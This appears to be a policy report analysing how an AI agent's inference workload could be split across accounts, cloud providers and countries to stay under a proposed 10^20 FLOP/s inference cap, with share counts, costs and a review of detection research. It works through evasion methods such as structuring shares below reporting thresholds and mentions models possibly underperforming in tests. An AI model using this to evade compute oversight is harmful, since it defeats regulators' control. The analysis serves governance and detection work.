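# Splitting AI agent workloads across cloud providers and countries to evade inference caps

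## What an inference cap limits and how an agent could be split to stay under it

An inference cap is a legal limit on how fast an AI system may compute while it runs. Inference is the running of a trained model to produce outputs, while training is the large one-off computation that creates the model. A cap would be measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication on a chip. Some writers on AI risk want governments to impose such a limit on the most powerful systems, but no government had done so by early December 2026, so far as public records show. The idea has an obvious weakness, because cloud companies in many countries rent out computing power. Someone who wanted more speed than the law allowed could split an AI system between companies or countries and keep each part under the limit.

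### Why limit the speed of a running system

The worry is mostly about agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and often directing copies of themselves. A chatbot that answers one question at a time has to wait for a person to ask the next, but an agent chooses its own next step, so its operator can make it faster, or run more copies of it, by adding chips. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI risk, makes the most specific proposal for a cap. Aguirre argues that an AI that competed with human experts would not tire, would run faster whenever its operator added computing power, and could be copied along with everything it had learned. He wants limits on both training and running AI systems, so that they become neither too powerful nor too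 fast for people to control.

How much an AI system can do at a given computing speed depends heavily on the model. Aguirre takes the original GPT-4, which needed about 560 trillion FLOP for each token (a word or piece of a word), and assumes that seven tokens a second match the pace of human thought. That requires a few times 10^15 FLOP/s, and a comparable later model may need only a tenth as much. Under his proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, an operator could run some 25,000 streams of the original GPT-4 at human pace. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, needs far more computation. Aguirre estimates that it used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test. A competent person solves such a puzzle in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching human speed takes roughly 10^20 FLOP/s, and an operator at the cap could run only one such solver. Both estimates are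 rough and concern models that have since been overtaken, but the gap between them suggests that a cap would first constrain operators who get better answers by using more computation at the time of use.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, argues that capability increasingly depends on what happens after training, through repeated sampling, longer chains of reasoning and software that turns a model into an agent. In its illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses heavy inference. A regulator who looks only at training would miss the second model.

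### The limits in *Keep the Future Human*

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, proposes two caps. One limits the total computation behind any AI output, including training, to 10^27 FLOP. Under the other, the inference cap, "jurisdictions hosting AI systems" would limit the compute rate of model outputs to 10^20 FLOP/s at first and adjust the number later. That rate is equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each.

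Obligations would start well below the cap. Operators would report to a regulator on any model running above 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s, at first with good-faith estimates every quarter. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add closer verification for any cluster (a group of chips joined by fast links to work on one computation) capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. A remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would receive measurements from the chips and regularly renew their permission to compute. An operator who spread one model over many clusters below that capacity would avoid the verification but still owe the report, because the reporting duty applies to the running model as a whole.

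Operators also have a financial reason to make a system appear to use little compute. The appendixes propose strict liability for harm done by highly capable, general and autonomous systems, meaning that the operator would pay whether or not anyone proves fault. One exemption covers systems below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which is 10^19 FLOP/s or less for running speed.

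Aguirre prefers to regulate computation because officials can count it and few companies supply the hardware. He concedes that it is a blunt tool, since computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The computation needed for a given capability also falls over time. He cites a study in which the amount needed to reach a given image recognition score fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs the full cap today would need a tenth of it in about two and a half years, and its operator would no longer have a reason to split it. His proposal therefore provides for lowering the cap.

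Part of the enforcement would be built into the chips, for example through an allow-list that restricts which other chips each one can network with. This limits cluster size. It suits training, which currently needs very fast connections between chips, but would do less against an agent whose parts exchange short text messages through ordinary servers.

### How the counting rule works

A speed limit on an AI system needs a rule for what belongs to the system. The appendixes base theirs on the "compute causal graph" of an output, such as a finished piece of software. The graph contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes the inference that wrote the software, the preparation of the inputs and the training of the model. If an input came from an AI model, the graph also includes the computations behind that input, and so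 on backwards. The tracing stops where a human made a significant change to the input.

The operator must include in the graph any earlier computation that could have affected the output through some physical path, unless there is a clear reason to believe that it had no effect. Output Compute, a term from the appendixes, is the total computation in the graph. The rate is the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time between the two outputs. Training contributes the same amount to every output of a given model, so it does not affect the rate.

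Tracing such a graph in full would take logs from every machine involved and a judgement about every human edit. The appendixes also give a shortcut for a single network doing inference at a steady rate, which is to take the total speed of the cluster running it as the approximate rate.

The full rule and the shortcut give the same result when one agent runs on one cluster, but they can differ when the operator splits the agent across several. Suppose an agent consists of a coordinating model and several thousand copies, and its operator places a third of the work with each of three cloud companies, at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s apiece. The copies send their results to the coordinator, whose next output depends on all of them. Under the causal graph, this is one system running at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is over the cap. Measured by cluster speed, it is three systems, each at 40% of the cap. The operator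 has broken the rule, though each measurement looks lawful. Enforcement therefore depends largely on finding out that the three shares belong to one system.

Cluster speed can also overstate how much computation a single customer uses. A company that serves a model to thousands of unrelated customers may run a cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP/s even though no single customer's outputs depend on more than a small fraction of it. A regulator who relied on cluster speed alone would flag that company and miss the split agent. To correct the overcount, the regulator would have to assign computation to customers, which requires knowing who they are.

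The definition is vague too, because the appendixes do not explain what counts as "significant" human change. Pasting one share's results into another unchanged does not cut the graph, while rewriting them does, but it is hard to say how much editing in between would be enough. Waiting for a person to rewrite intermediate results would cost the agent much of its speed, so this route partly serves the purpose of the cap. The essay is also inconsistent about what the cap applies to. The chapter describes a rate limit on an AI system made of "connected neural networks and other software", whereas the appendixes' table of risk tiers prohibits "any model" above 10^20 FLOP/s. A statute that used the word "model" could let an operator legally split an agent between two different models, each under the cap.

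In a later phase of the reporting scheme that Keep the Future Human proposes, operators would attach to each model output a cryptographically attested record of the FLOP used to produce it and the speed at which the system ran. This would narrow the gap between what a cap limits and what can be measured. If a coordinating model had to add up the FLOP counts on everything it received, the total would include work done at different providers. But anyone can copy text without its attestation, and the receiving system cannot simply refuse unlabelled text, because text that people write has no count either.

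### Splitting by account, by provider and by country

Splitting an agent's work helps evade the cap only if the shares run at the same time. At the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, a job that needs 10^25 FLOP takes 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. An operator who runs the first half with one company and then the second half with another still waits 28 hours and complies with the cap, which is meant to hold the agent to that pace. Five shares running at once, each at the cap, finish in under six hours. The separate limit on total computation restricts agents that stay within the cap but run for a long time. An agent running at 10^20 FLOP/s without significant human input would use up 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, or sooner once its training is counted.

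The rate is an average over the interval between two outputs, so a system could compute at ten times the cap for one hour, sit idle for nine, and then release its result, averaging exactly the cap. Whether this works depends on whether a technical standard counts the finished report or each token as an output. Cluster speed can't be averaged down this way, because it is based on what the hardware is doing or could do.

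In banking, structuring means breaking a large sum of cash into deposits small enough to avoid a reporting rule. Compute structuring similarly means dividing or disguising a workload so that each part stays below a regulatory threshold.

An operator can split an agent's workload in different ways, and the choice determines who could notice. The simplest way is to divide it among accounts held under different customer names at one cloud company. That company owns the machines, bills the accounts and sees at least some of the traffic between them, so it may well have everything it needs to link them, if it looks and the law permits it to look. The evasion depends on false or borrowed names, so the fact to establish is each account's beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls it.

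If the workload is split across providers, no single provider can see the total, because each has good records of only its own share. Only a body that receives reports from all of them can add up the shares, and only if it can identify the customer as the same one in each report. In the example of the three cloud companies, each share runs at forty times Aguirre's reporting threshold, so the regulator would have all three reports and would only need to connect them. Shares below the threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would not be reported, but the operator would need a great many of them.

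If an agent is split across countries, even accurate and well-matched records may never reach the same authority. A share that runs in a country with neither a cap nor a reporting duty is lawful there, and nobody has to tell the country with the cap about it. Aguirre makes the general point that people can usually get around a local ban on a technology by moving. He proposes an international agreement, a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls that keep advanced chips from countries that do not sign. Until such an agreement exists, each host country has to decide how to count the part of a system that runs elsewhere. The causal graph does not depend on borders, so a statute that adopted it whole would make a domestic operator answerable for foreign shares too. That would be a bold claim of jurisdiction and hard to prove in court.

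A customer can combine these splits freely, and each share of the workload can take one of two forms. The customer may rent processors, storage and networks and run its own software on them, which is called infrastructure-as-a-service. Or it may pay for a hosted model API and send requests over the internet to a model that someone else runs. In the second case the customer never controls a chip, and the seller, which normally bills by the token, would have to convert tokens into FLOP/s before it could apply a cap.

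### What the law limits now

Existing compute thresholds concern training. Ansari lists the main ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a United States executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. None of the regimes he lists, including the United Kingdom's non-statutory code, imposes an obligation on inference. These thresholds also differ from a cap in purpose. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a training threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, whereas Aguirre's cap is a prohibition.

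Published accounts of Washington's frontier AI policy documents from autumn 2026 do not mention an inference cap. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but nothing in it legally compels them to change their behaviour (Homeland Security Newswire, *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three measures before Congress as of 4 December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a cap. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to adhere to bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is such an input, so CAISI could conceivably limit the agents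 that a company runs on its own research. That power would not cover agents rented for any other purpose.

Two companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar aim to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar's would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, both bills are in committee and would impose a pause on systems trained on more than 10^25 operations, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. This threshold is again based on training compute rather than inference.

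Company leaders have proposed other kinds of limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, among his principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a much more capable new model could not help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. It also reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

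Other proposals would increase inference. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the government require AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave less for building stronger models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, likewise wants incentives to move computing power towards inference and new applications if the automation of AI research passes a danger threshold. Both proposals are based on the view that the risk comes from what companies do with computing power internally, and that selling inference to the public is safer.

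| Proposal | What it limits | Unit and suggested value |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Speed at which an AI system runs | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Sanders–Casar bills, as Landes reports them | Computation used in training | 10^25 operations |
| SAFE AI Act draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development | CAISI would decide |
| Amodei | Use of a new model to build its successors | 60 to 90 days of waiting |
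| OpenAI's leaders, as Business Standard reports | Margin by which AI exceeds human abilities | Successive capability thresholds |
| AI Futures Project | Computation not spent on outside customers | Minimum external share, e.g. 70% |

Only a limit on FLOP/s gives an operator a reason to split a running agent across cloud providers. A waiting period or a capability threshold applies to every copy of a model wherever it runs, so dividing the copies among providers would not evade the limit. But those limits require officials to measure capability, and AI Futures Project warns that companies might make their models underperform in tests.

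AI Futures Project notes that a company could also get around the percentage rule by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and hand the results back, so that internal work looks like customer demand. It proposes giving auditors extensive access inside the company to check that external inference really is external. The auditors would have to establish whose purposes a customer's account serves, as would anyone trying to link the parts of a split agent.

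## How many shares a split would need: calculations from the proposed cap

An operator who wants to run an agent at a total rate R, with every share below a legal threshold T, needs more than R/T shares. The formula works for any threshold expressed as a speed, so the operator needs many more shares to stay under the reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s than under the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. It assumes that all the shares run at once, each close to T. Uneven shares raise the number needed.

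Suppose the operator wants three times the cap, or 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100 performs 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the agent would need about 303,000 of them. Each share has to stay below the cap, and three equal shares would each reach it, so the operator needs four. Keeping every share under the reporting threshold would take 301 shares.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a much lower threshold. Scher and colleagues have proposed an international agreement that would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be registered and monitored. The agreement's compute limits concern training, but the registration rule applies whatever a cluster runs. An operator who kept every cluster at 16 H100s would need about 18,900 clusters.

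| Threshold each share stays under | Shares needed | H100s per share | Hardware per share | Rent per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, 10^20 FLOP/s | 4 | 75,800 | $3.8 billion | $208,000 an hour |
| Reporting threshold, 10^18 FLOP/s | 301 | 1,007 | $51 million | $2,760 an hour |
| Registration limit, 16 H100s | 18,900 | 16 | $0.8 million | $44 an hour |

These counts depend on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same 303,000 chips could run at 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the operator would need seven shares to stay under the cap. Keep the Future Human defines the rate in its appendixes in "FLOP/s or other units" and does not specify a precision. A statute would have to specify one, or operators and regulators could reach different counts for the same machines.

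Each share normally has to hold a complete copy of the model in its chips' memory, which limits how small a share can be. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter (the numbers that training sets in a model), that fits a model with a little over a trillion parameters and leaves almost no room for the text the agents are working on. An operator could get more memory under the same limit by using older chips, since 50 Nvidia A100s count as fewer than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes. Rahman recommends registration thresholds for memory as well as speed, which would limit this use of older chips.

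### What the computing power costs

Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover the server and network. On that basis, the 303,000 chips cost about $15.3 billion however the operator divides them. Using more shares adds contracts, accounts and administration, but hardly any hardware.

Renting avoids the upfront cost. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of transactions with neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 per H100-hour in mid-October 2026. At that price, also used in the table, the whole agent costs about $830,000 an hour, or $7.3 billion a year. Buying the chips would become cheaper than renting after roughly two years, excluding electricity and staff.

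Other prices are much higher. The median advertised rate in the same week was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives about $11.06 for Google Cloud on demand. S&P Global Energy, which announced daily price assessments for rented chips in late 2026, attributes the variation to chip generation, provider, type of service and contract. A customer who wanted tens of thousands of chips would negotiate, so the list prices are closer to a ceiling than an estimate. Even at the lowest of these prices, only a very large company or a government could pay for the worked example.

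### From FLOP/s to agents

Readers can't easily tell from a limit in FLOP/s how many agents it allows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the standard approximation that a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition, plus a term that grows with the length of the text it is working on. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.

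A model with 49 billion active parameters uses 98 billion FLOP per token. Chips rarely reach their peak speed when they generate text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If they achieve 20% of it, each token takes up 490 billion FLOP of chip capacity. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second then needs 2.45 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and one H100 can serve about 40 such agents. The cap allows about 4 million agents, not counting the work of reading prompts.

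Anthropic reportedly had some 30,000 agents on one internal platform in September 2026. With these assumptions, 30,000 agents need 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 740 H100s, which is less than 1% of the cap. An operator at this scale could run all its agents in a single account without reaching the reporting threshold, so it has no reason to split them.

That result is much more generous than Aguirre's 25,000 streams of the original GPT-4, mostly because he uses a figure of 560 trillion FLOP per token. At two operations per parameter, that would imply a model with 280 trillion active parameters, far more than any published model has. His figure may be a thousand times too high, since 560 billion FLOP per token would fit a model with 280 billion active parameters. If so, the cap would allow about 25 million such streams and would limit ordinary text generation much less than his essay suggests.

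The assumptions behind the 4 million agents can mislead in the other direction too, and the answer moves a long way with each of them:

| Assumptions | Agents allowed by the cap | Share of the cap used by 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion active parameters, 20% utilisation, no reading | 4.1 million | 0.7% |
| Ten times as many active parameters | 410,000 | 7% |
| Utilisation of 50% | 10 million | 0.3% |
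| Utilisation of 5% | 1 million | 3% |
| Ten new tokens read for each one written | 370,000 | 8% |
| Larger model, 5% utilisation and ten tokens read | 9,300 | 320% |

Reading adds to an agent's compute use because the model has to process every new token from files, web pages and tool results. Software can store the results of processing text the model has already read, but without that storage an operator might process a hundred tokens for each one written. In that case 30,000 agents would use about three-quarters of the cap. This probably overstates their compute use, since chips run closer to their peak speed when reading a long text than when writing one token at a time.

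Each token also takes more compute when the text is long. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' formula, the second term is twice the product of the number of layers, the width of the attention mechanism and the length of the text. With 60 layers, a width of 6,000 and a text of 100,000 tokens, this term comes to 72 billion FLOP, about three-quarters of the compute needed for the parameters. The cap would then allow about 2.35 million agents instead of 4.1 million. The reduction would be smaller for models whose attention uses less compute.

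Market prices offer a rough check. In early 2026 an H100 rented for $2.35 an hour on a one-year contract, so an agent in the base case would cost about six cents an hour, or 32 cents per million tokens. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the firm's own cost for AI tools at around $5 per million tokens, about 15 times as much. Part of the gap must be the seller's margin, but even if the whole gap were computation, 30,000 agents would use only about 11% of the cap.

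The last row of the table is the case where a cap would bind. Its 30,000 agents need about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, close to the worked example, and each occupies about 11 H100s. An operator would reach that point with a very large model that processes a lot of input and uses its chips inefficiently, or with one that generates many answers before choosing.

Utilisation also raises the legal question of which measure the cap should use. At 20% utilisation, Aguirre's causal graph gives a rate one-fifth of that from his cluster-speed shortcut, so the cap would allow 20 million agents in the base case. A cloud provider can work out peak speed from its billing records, which show how many chips a customer has rented, but it has to take measurements from the machines to count the operations performed.

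### Traffic between the shares

The cost of the links would limit a split if the shares had to exchange data as fast as chips inside a cluster do, but agents that exchange text need little bandwidth. Four bytes are enough to identify a token. If 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second and every token crossed from one site to another, the links would carry 6 megabytes a second, or about 50 Mbit/s. Rahman gives the average upload speed of an American internet connection as 57 Mbit/s.

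At the cap, 4 million agents would produce about 6.5 Gbit/s of traffic. That is too much for a household connection, but a single link between servers in a data centre carries 400 Gbit/s or more. Delay also matters little. An agent could write five tokens during a 100-millisecond round trip, a minor loss if it works for several minutes between messages. Split training needs far more communication between sites because they have to keep their copies of the model in step.

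The agents would run out of computing power to read each other's messages long before they ran out of network bandwidth. If each of the 30,000 agents read everything the others wrote, each would have to process 1.5 million tokens a second. Together they would need more than 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, over 40 times the cap, even with chips at full speed. An operator would need to have agents send short summaries to a few coordinators, which would also produce the least traffic between sites. Agents that exchanged video, large datasets or copies of the model would send much more, and their traffic might stand out.

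### Would it take more than ten providers?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimate that a developer would need more than ten cloud providers to evade a threshold on training compute by splitting the work. They assume that regulators set the threshold slightly above the largest current models, as the 2023 American executive order did at 10^26 operations, and that the next generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so R/T is about ten. They also expect a provider to notice a split among its own data centres fairly easily, so each share needs a separate provider. They argue that it would be hard to find that many companies with enough capacity, and harder still to do so unnoticed.

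The factor of ten has no equivalent in inference. A developer gains little from a training run only 50% larger than the last one, so a small overshoot is hardly worthwhile, but an operator of agents can use every additional FLOP/s to run more copies. Exceeding the cap by half takes two providers, and running at three times the cap takes four. But each provider has to be large. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, while a share just under the inference cap needs about 101,000 for as long as the agent runs.

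The estimate is far too low if the operator also has to stay under the reporting threshold. That would take 301 shares and, at one share per provider, 301 providers. Heim and colleagues' reasoning therefore applies best where a duty to report starts well below the cap, and it is little reassurance where the cap is the only limit.

Few companies could host shares of the larger size. Heim and colleagues name nine hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, and at least one of them, Meta, kept its chips mainly for its own use. Some neoclouds have joined them since. SemiAnalysis describes contracts for 50 to 100 megawatts, or 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each GB300 is at least as fast as its predecessor, the GB200, a 100-megawatt contract provides about 10^20 FLOP/s, the whole cap. A share in the worked example would need about 70 megawatts. But AI companies dominate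 such deals, which usually last four or five years, and reserve the capacity early.

There are many more candidate providers for shares just below the reporting threshold. IntuitionLabs reports that AWS offers clusters of up to 20,000 H100 or H200 chips, about 20 times the threshold. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Liquid Compute, a New York company building an exchange for computing power, tracks more than 200 neoclouds. EconoTimes' sample of advertised prices came from 34 providers. Neither count includes how many chips each company has, and a firm with a few hundred H100s could not host one share of 1,007. If there are only 200 or so sellers, some would have to host several shares under different customer names, and the operator would lose the main advantage of splitting across providers.

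Splitting a workload also requires providers with chips to rent. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half the providers it asked were sold out. Buyers had already taken all the capacity due to open before August or September. In November, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* that Nvidia's finance chief had told investors that all the chips it had supplied to cloud companies were in full use. Within days, though, The Business Times described data centres in Asia trying to sell spare capacity to American buyers, after Washington tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms. Capacity that was unavailable in the spring might therefore be on offer by the winter, in particular places and for a short time.

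The number of company names also overstates how independent the sellers are. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers often sign for a neocloud's capacity and resell it to an AI company, so two shares under contracts with different firms could sit in the same building. It has also heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters. These sellers appear on no list of providers and may know little about their tenants.

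### How the two thresholds decide who could evade

To exceed a cap C, even slightly, while keeping every share under a reporting threshold T, an operator needs more than C/T shares. That is at least 101 shares with Aguirre's numbers, or more than 6,300 with registration at 16 H100s. The number of shares needed depends on the ratio of the cap to the reporting threshold, although the level of the cap determines who would want to evade it.

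Reaching a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s takes about $5 billion of hardware, or $2.4 billion a year in rent at the October price. That limits the problem to a small group of AI companies, cloud companies and governments, which are also the actors that depend least on outside providers. Heim and colleagues point out that many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do, as OpenAI has with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, and that both sides then have a motive to report falsely. Such an operator might hide the excess in its own data centres, where no independent provider would see it, instead of signing 101 outside contracts.

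A cap a hundred times lower would affect many more people. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s costs about $51 million in hardware or $24 million a year in rent, which a well-funded start-up or criminal group could afford. To keep the same ratio between the thresholds, the regulator would have to require reports for about ten H100s or more. A customer can rent that many for less than $30 an hour, so most reports would come from university laboratories and small firms, and the regulator would have to find a split agent among those reports.

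Faster chips make any fixed threshold stricter for ordinary users. Nvidia's GB200 rack, a cabinet with 72 chips, runs at 1.62 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. That is ten times the 16-H100 limit, and seven racks exceed the reporting threshold. A regulator could raise the thresholds to spare small customers, but more efficient models would meanwhile let an operator run more agents below them.

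## Models of split training and what carries over to inference

Splitting an agent among multiple customers helps its operator only if nobody works out that the shares belong together. The formal research on this problem concerns training. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could spot a split training run from records they mostly keep already. Rahman simulates training across sites too small to be covered by any proposed register and concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold this way.

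The two conclusions are compatible because Seferis and Fist's evader rents machines from companies that keep records, while Rahman's evader owns its machines. An operator who splits a running agent across cloud providers also rents, but the parts of the agent exchange far less data than the parts of a training run, and much of Seferis and Fist's method depends on that heavier exchange.

### Why the parts of a training run have to communicate

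During training, a model predicts pieces of text, and software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters. To speed this up, developers give each of many groups of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. The copies have to combine their adjustments, or their parameters will diverge. In ordinary training, each copy exchanges about as much data as the model contains, often hundreds of gigabytes, after every step.

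*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example of how synchronising copies of a model over the public internet slows training. If each step takes four seconds and synchronising after it takes 60, the chips compute for only 6.25% of the time. If the copies synchronise every 500 steps, or about every half hour, the chips compute for more than 97% of the time. Synchronising so rarely used to damage the model, but newer methods such as DiLoCo (2023) largely avoid the damage. The copies of INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained over the internet, synchronised every 38 minutes. Models trained this way have so far scored lower on benchmarks than ordinary models of similar size.

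Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute computing power and nobody is in charge. A split agent with a single operator is distributed in this sense, so a regulator who links the parts of its workload has someone to hold responsible.

### Seferis and Fist's detection method

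Seferis and Fist consider three ways to hide a training run. The developer can run it in stages under different accounts, with each stage continuing from the partly trained model that the last one produced. It can run parts side by side with several providers and synchronise them from time to time. Or it can disguise the run as something else, such as a weather simulation or the serving of a finished model. Their method rests on five assumptions:

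- Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to host the training of a frontier model.
- Those companies can record the hardware each customer reserves, the traffic between servers, the data going in and out, and the energy used, all without reading the customer's code or data.
- They can run a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme, which means verifying who each customer is.
- They can report large workloads and their owners to each other or to a central body.
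- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, so regulators have succeeded if evasion takes three years or more.

Seferis and Fist think most of this is already in place, except for reporting, which exists only in part. They expect the main obstacle to be political because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate.

Their algorithm classifies one workload at a time. If the customer has declared the workload to be training, the algorithm classifies it as training. Otherwise it compares three quantities with thresholds: total operations, throughput (operations per second) and bandwidth between nodes (individual servers). A workload that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, one that reaches one or two as potentially training, and one that reaches none as not training.

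The linking algorithm takes one customer ID, collects all its workloads that might be training, and looks at every period in which they ran. It adds up the compute of workloads that ran one after another. It also adds up the compute of workloads that ran at the same time, but only if the data they exchanged exceeded a fourth threshold. It then checks combinations of the two. If a total exceeds the legal limit on training compute, or the average speed exceeds the throughput threshold, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

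Seferis and Fist describe how to choose the four thresholds but suggest a number for only one:

| Quantity | How Seferis and Fist would set the threshold |
|---|---|
| Total operations | The legal limit for a customer's combined workloads; about a hundredth of it, or 10^24 where the limit is 10^26, for classifying a single workload |
| Throughput | Low enough that training a frontier model below it takes at least three to four years |
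| Bandwidth between nodes | About the speed of the best connections between AI chips |
| Data exchanged between clusters | Model size times the number of synchronisations in a normal run, cut by a few orders of magnitude |

They argue that disguise fails because a customer can add to a training run but can't take anything away. Fake internet traffic or pointless calculations don't reduce the operations, speed and bandwidth that the training needs, and crossing a single threshold is enough for a flag. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had listed disguised workloads, and workloads split across accounts, providers or clusters, among the unsolved problems in classification. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises the objection that the defence "collapses" if tenants can hide training from their hosts. That probably overstates the danger for very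 large workloads, which the method flags by size alone.

Seferis and Fist support both algorithms with argument alone. They did not run either one on real or simulated workloads, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They accept extra false alarms because, they argue, few companies can afford frontier training and inspectors could visit them all. Their assumptions about what providers can record come from a paper by Heim and colleagues that Fist co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

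Seferis and Fist admit one failure case, in which the parts of a run exchange almost no data. For example, a developer might train the specialised sub-networks of a large model separately and merge them at the end. Researchers have tried this only at small scale. Detection would become harder still if the parts could shrink as their number grew, so that a hundred parts each needed only a hundredth of the work. Seferis and Fist think regulators might then need chips that can prove what they have computed.

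### Rahman's simulation of training on small sites

Rahman assumes that the developer owns its hardware and keeps each site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the level at which the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration. The sites communicate over ordinary broadband, and the training run may take up to about two years. His simulator estimates how much hardware the developer would need to pass three thresholds, and how much of the chips' work is wasted because the sites are small and far apart.

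| Threshold passed | Where it appears | Minimum hardware cost | Work left after losses from splitting | Ordinary run giving an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues' proposed ban | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53, a transparency law | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

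The losses come mainly from averaging the work of many model copies that have drifted apart. The last column shows a further loss, in quality, which occurs because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer gives a small model far more training than it can use. The run that passes 10^26 FLOP overtrains its model by a factor of 51. Together, the two losses mean that the chips perform about 12 operations for each one an efficient run would have needed.

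Breaking a training threshold is therefore much easier than getting the model the threshold was meant to control. For $3.8 billion, the developer breaks the 10^26 FLOP rule but gets a model only about as good as an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would produce. The law may count every operation, including wasted ones, in which case the developer would pass each threshold with less hardware than the table shows.

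The evidence for the 10^24 row is stronger than for the other two. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. His conclusions extrapolate from those experiments by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest threshold in the table and a two-hundredth of the highest. More cautious values for one of the efficiency factors would cut the quality-adjusted result by 49% for a run on 2,000 sites. Rahman considers it a robust finding that split training can cross the thresholds, but he warns that the numbers above 10^26 are substantially uncertain.

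Some of Rahman's assumptions favour the evader, namely that the developer has as much good training data as it wants, no site falls behind, and nobody notices the operation for up to two years. He thinks a six-month run would still cross the thresholds, but the costs in the table are minimums for the longer period, so a shorter run would presumably need more hardware.

The simulation is also relevant to Seferis and Fist's failure case, because the experiments they discuss used models of at most a billion parameters, while Covenant-72B had 72.7 billion. Its developers compressed the data exchanged between copies of the model 146-fold with little loss of quality. But Rahman's sites still send up to 40 Mbit/s, or about 320 terabytes each over two years.

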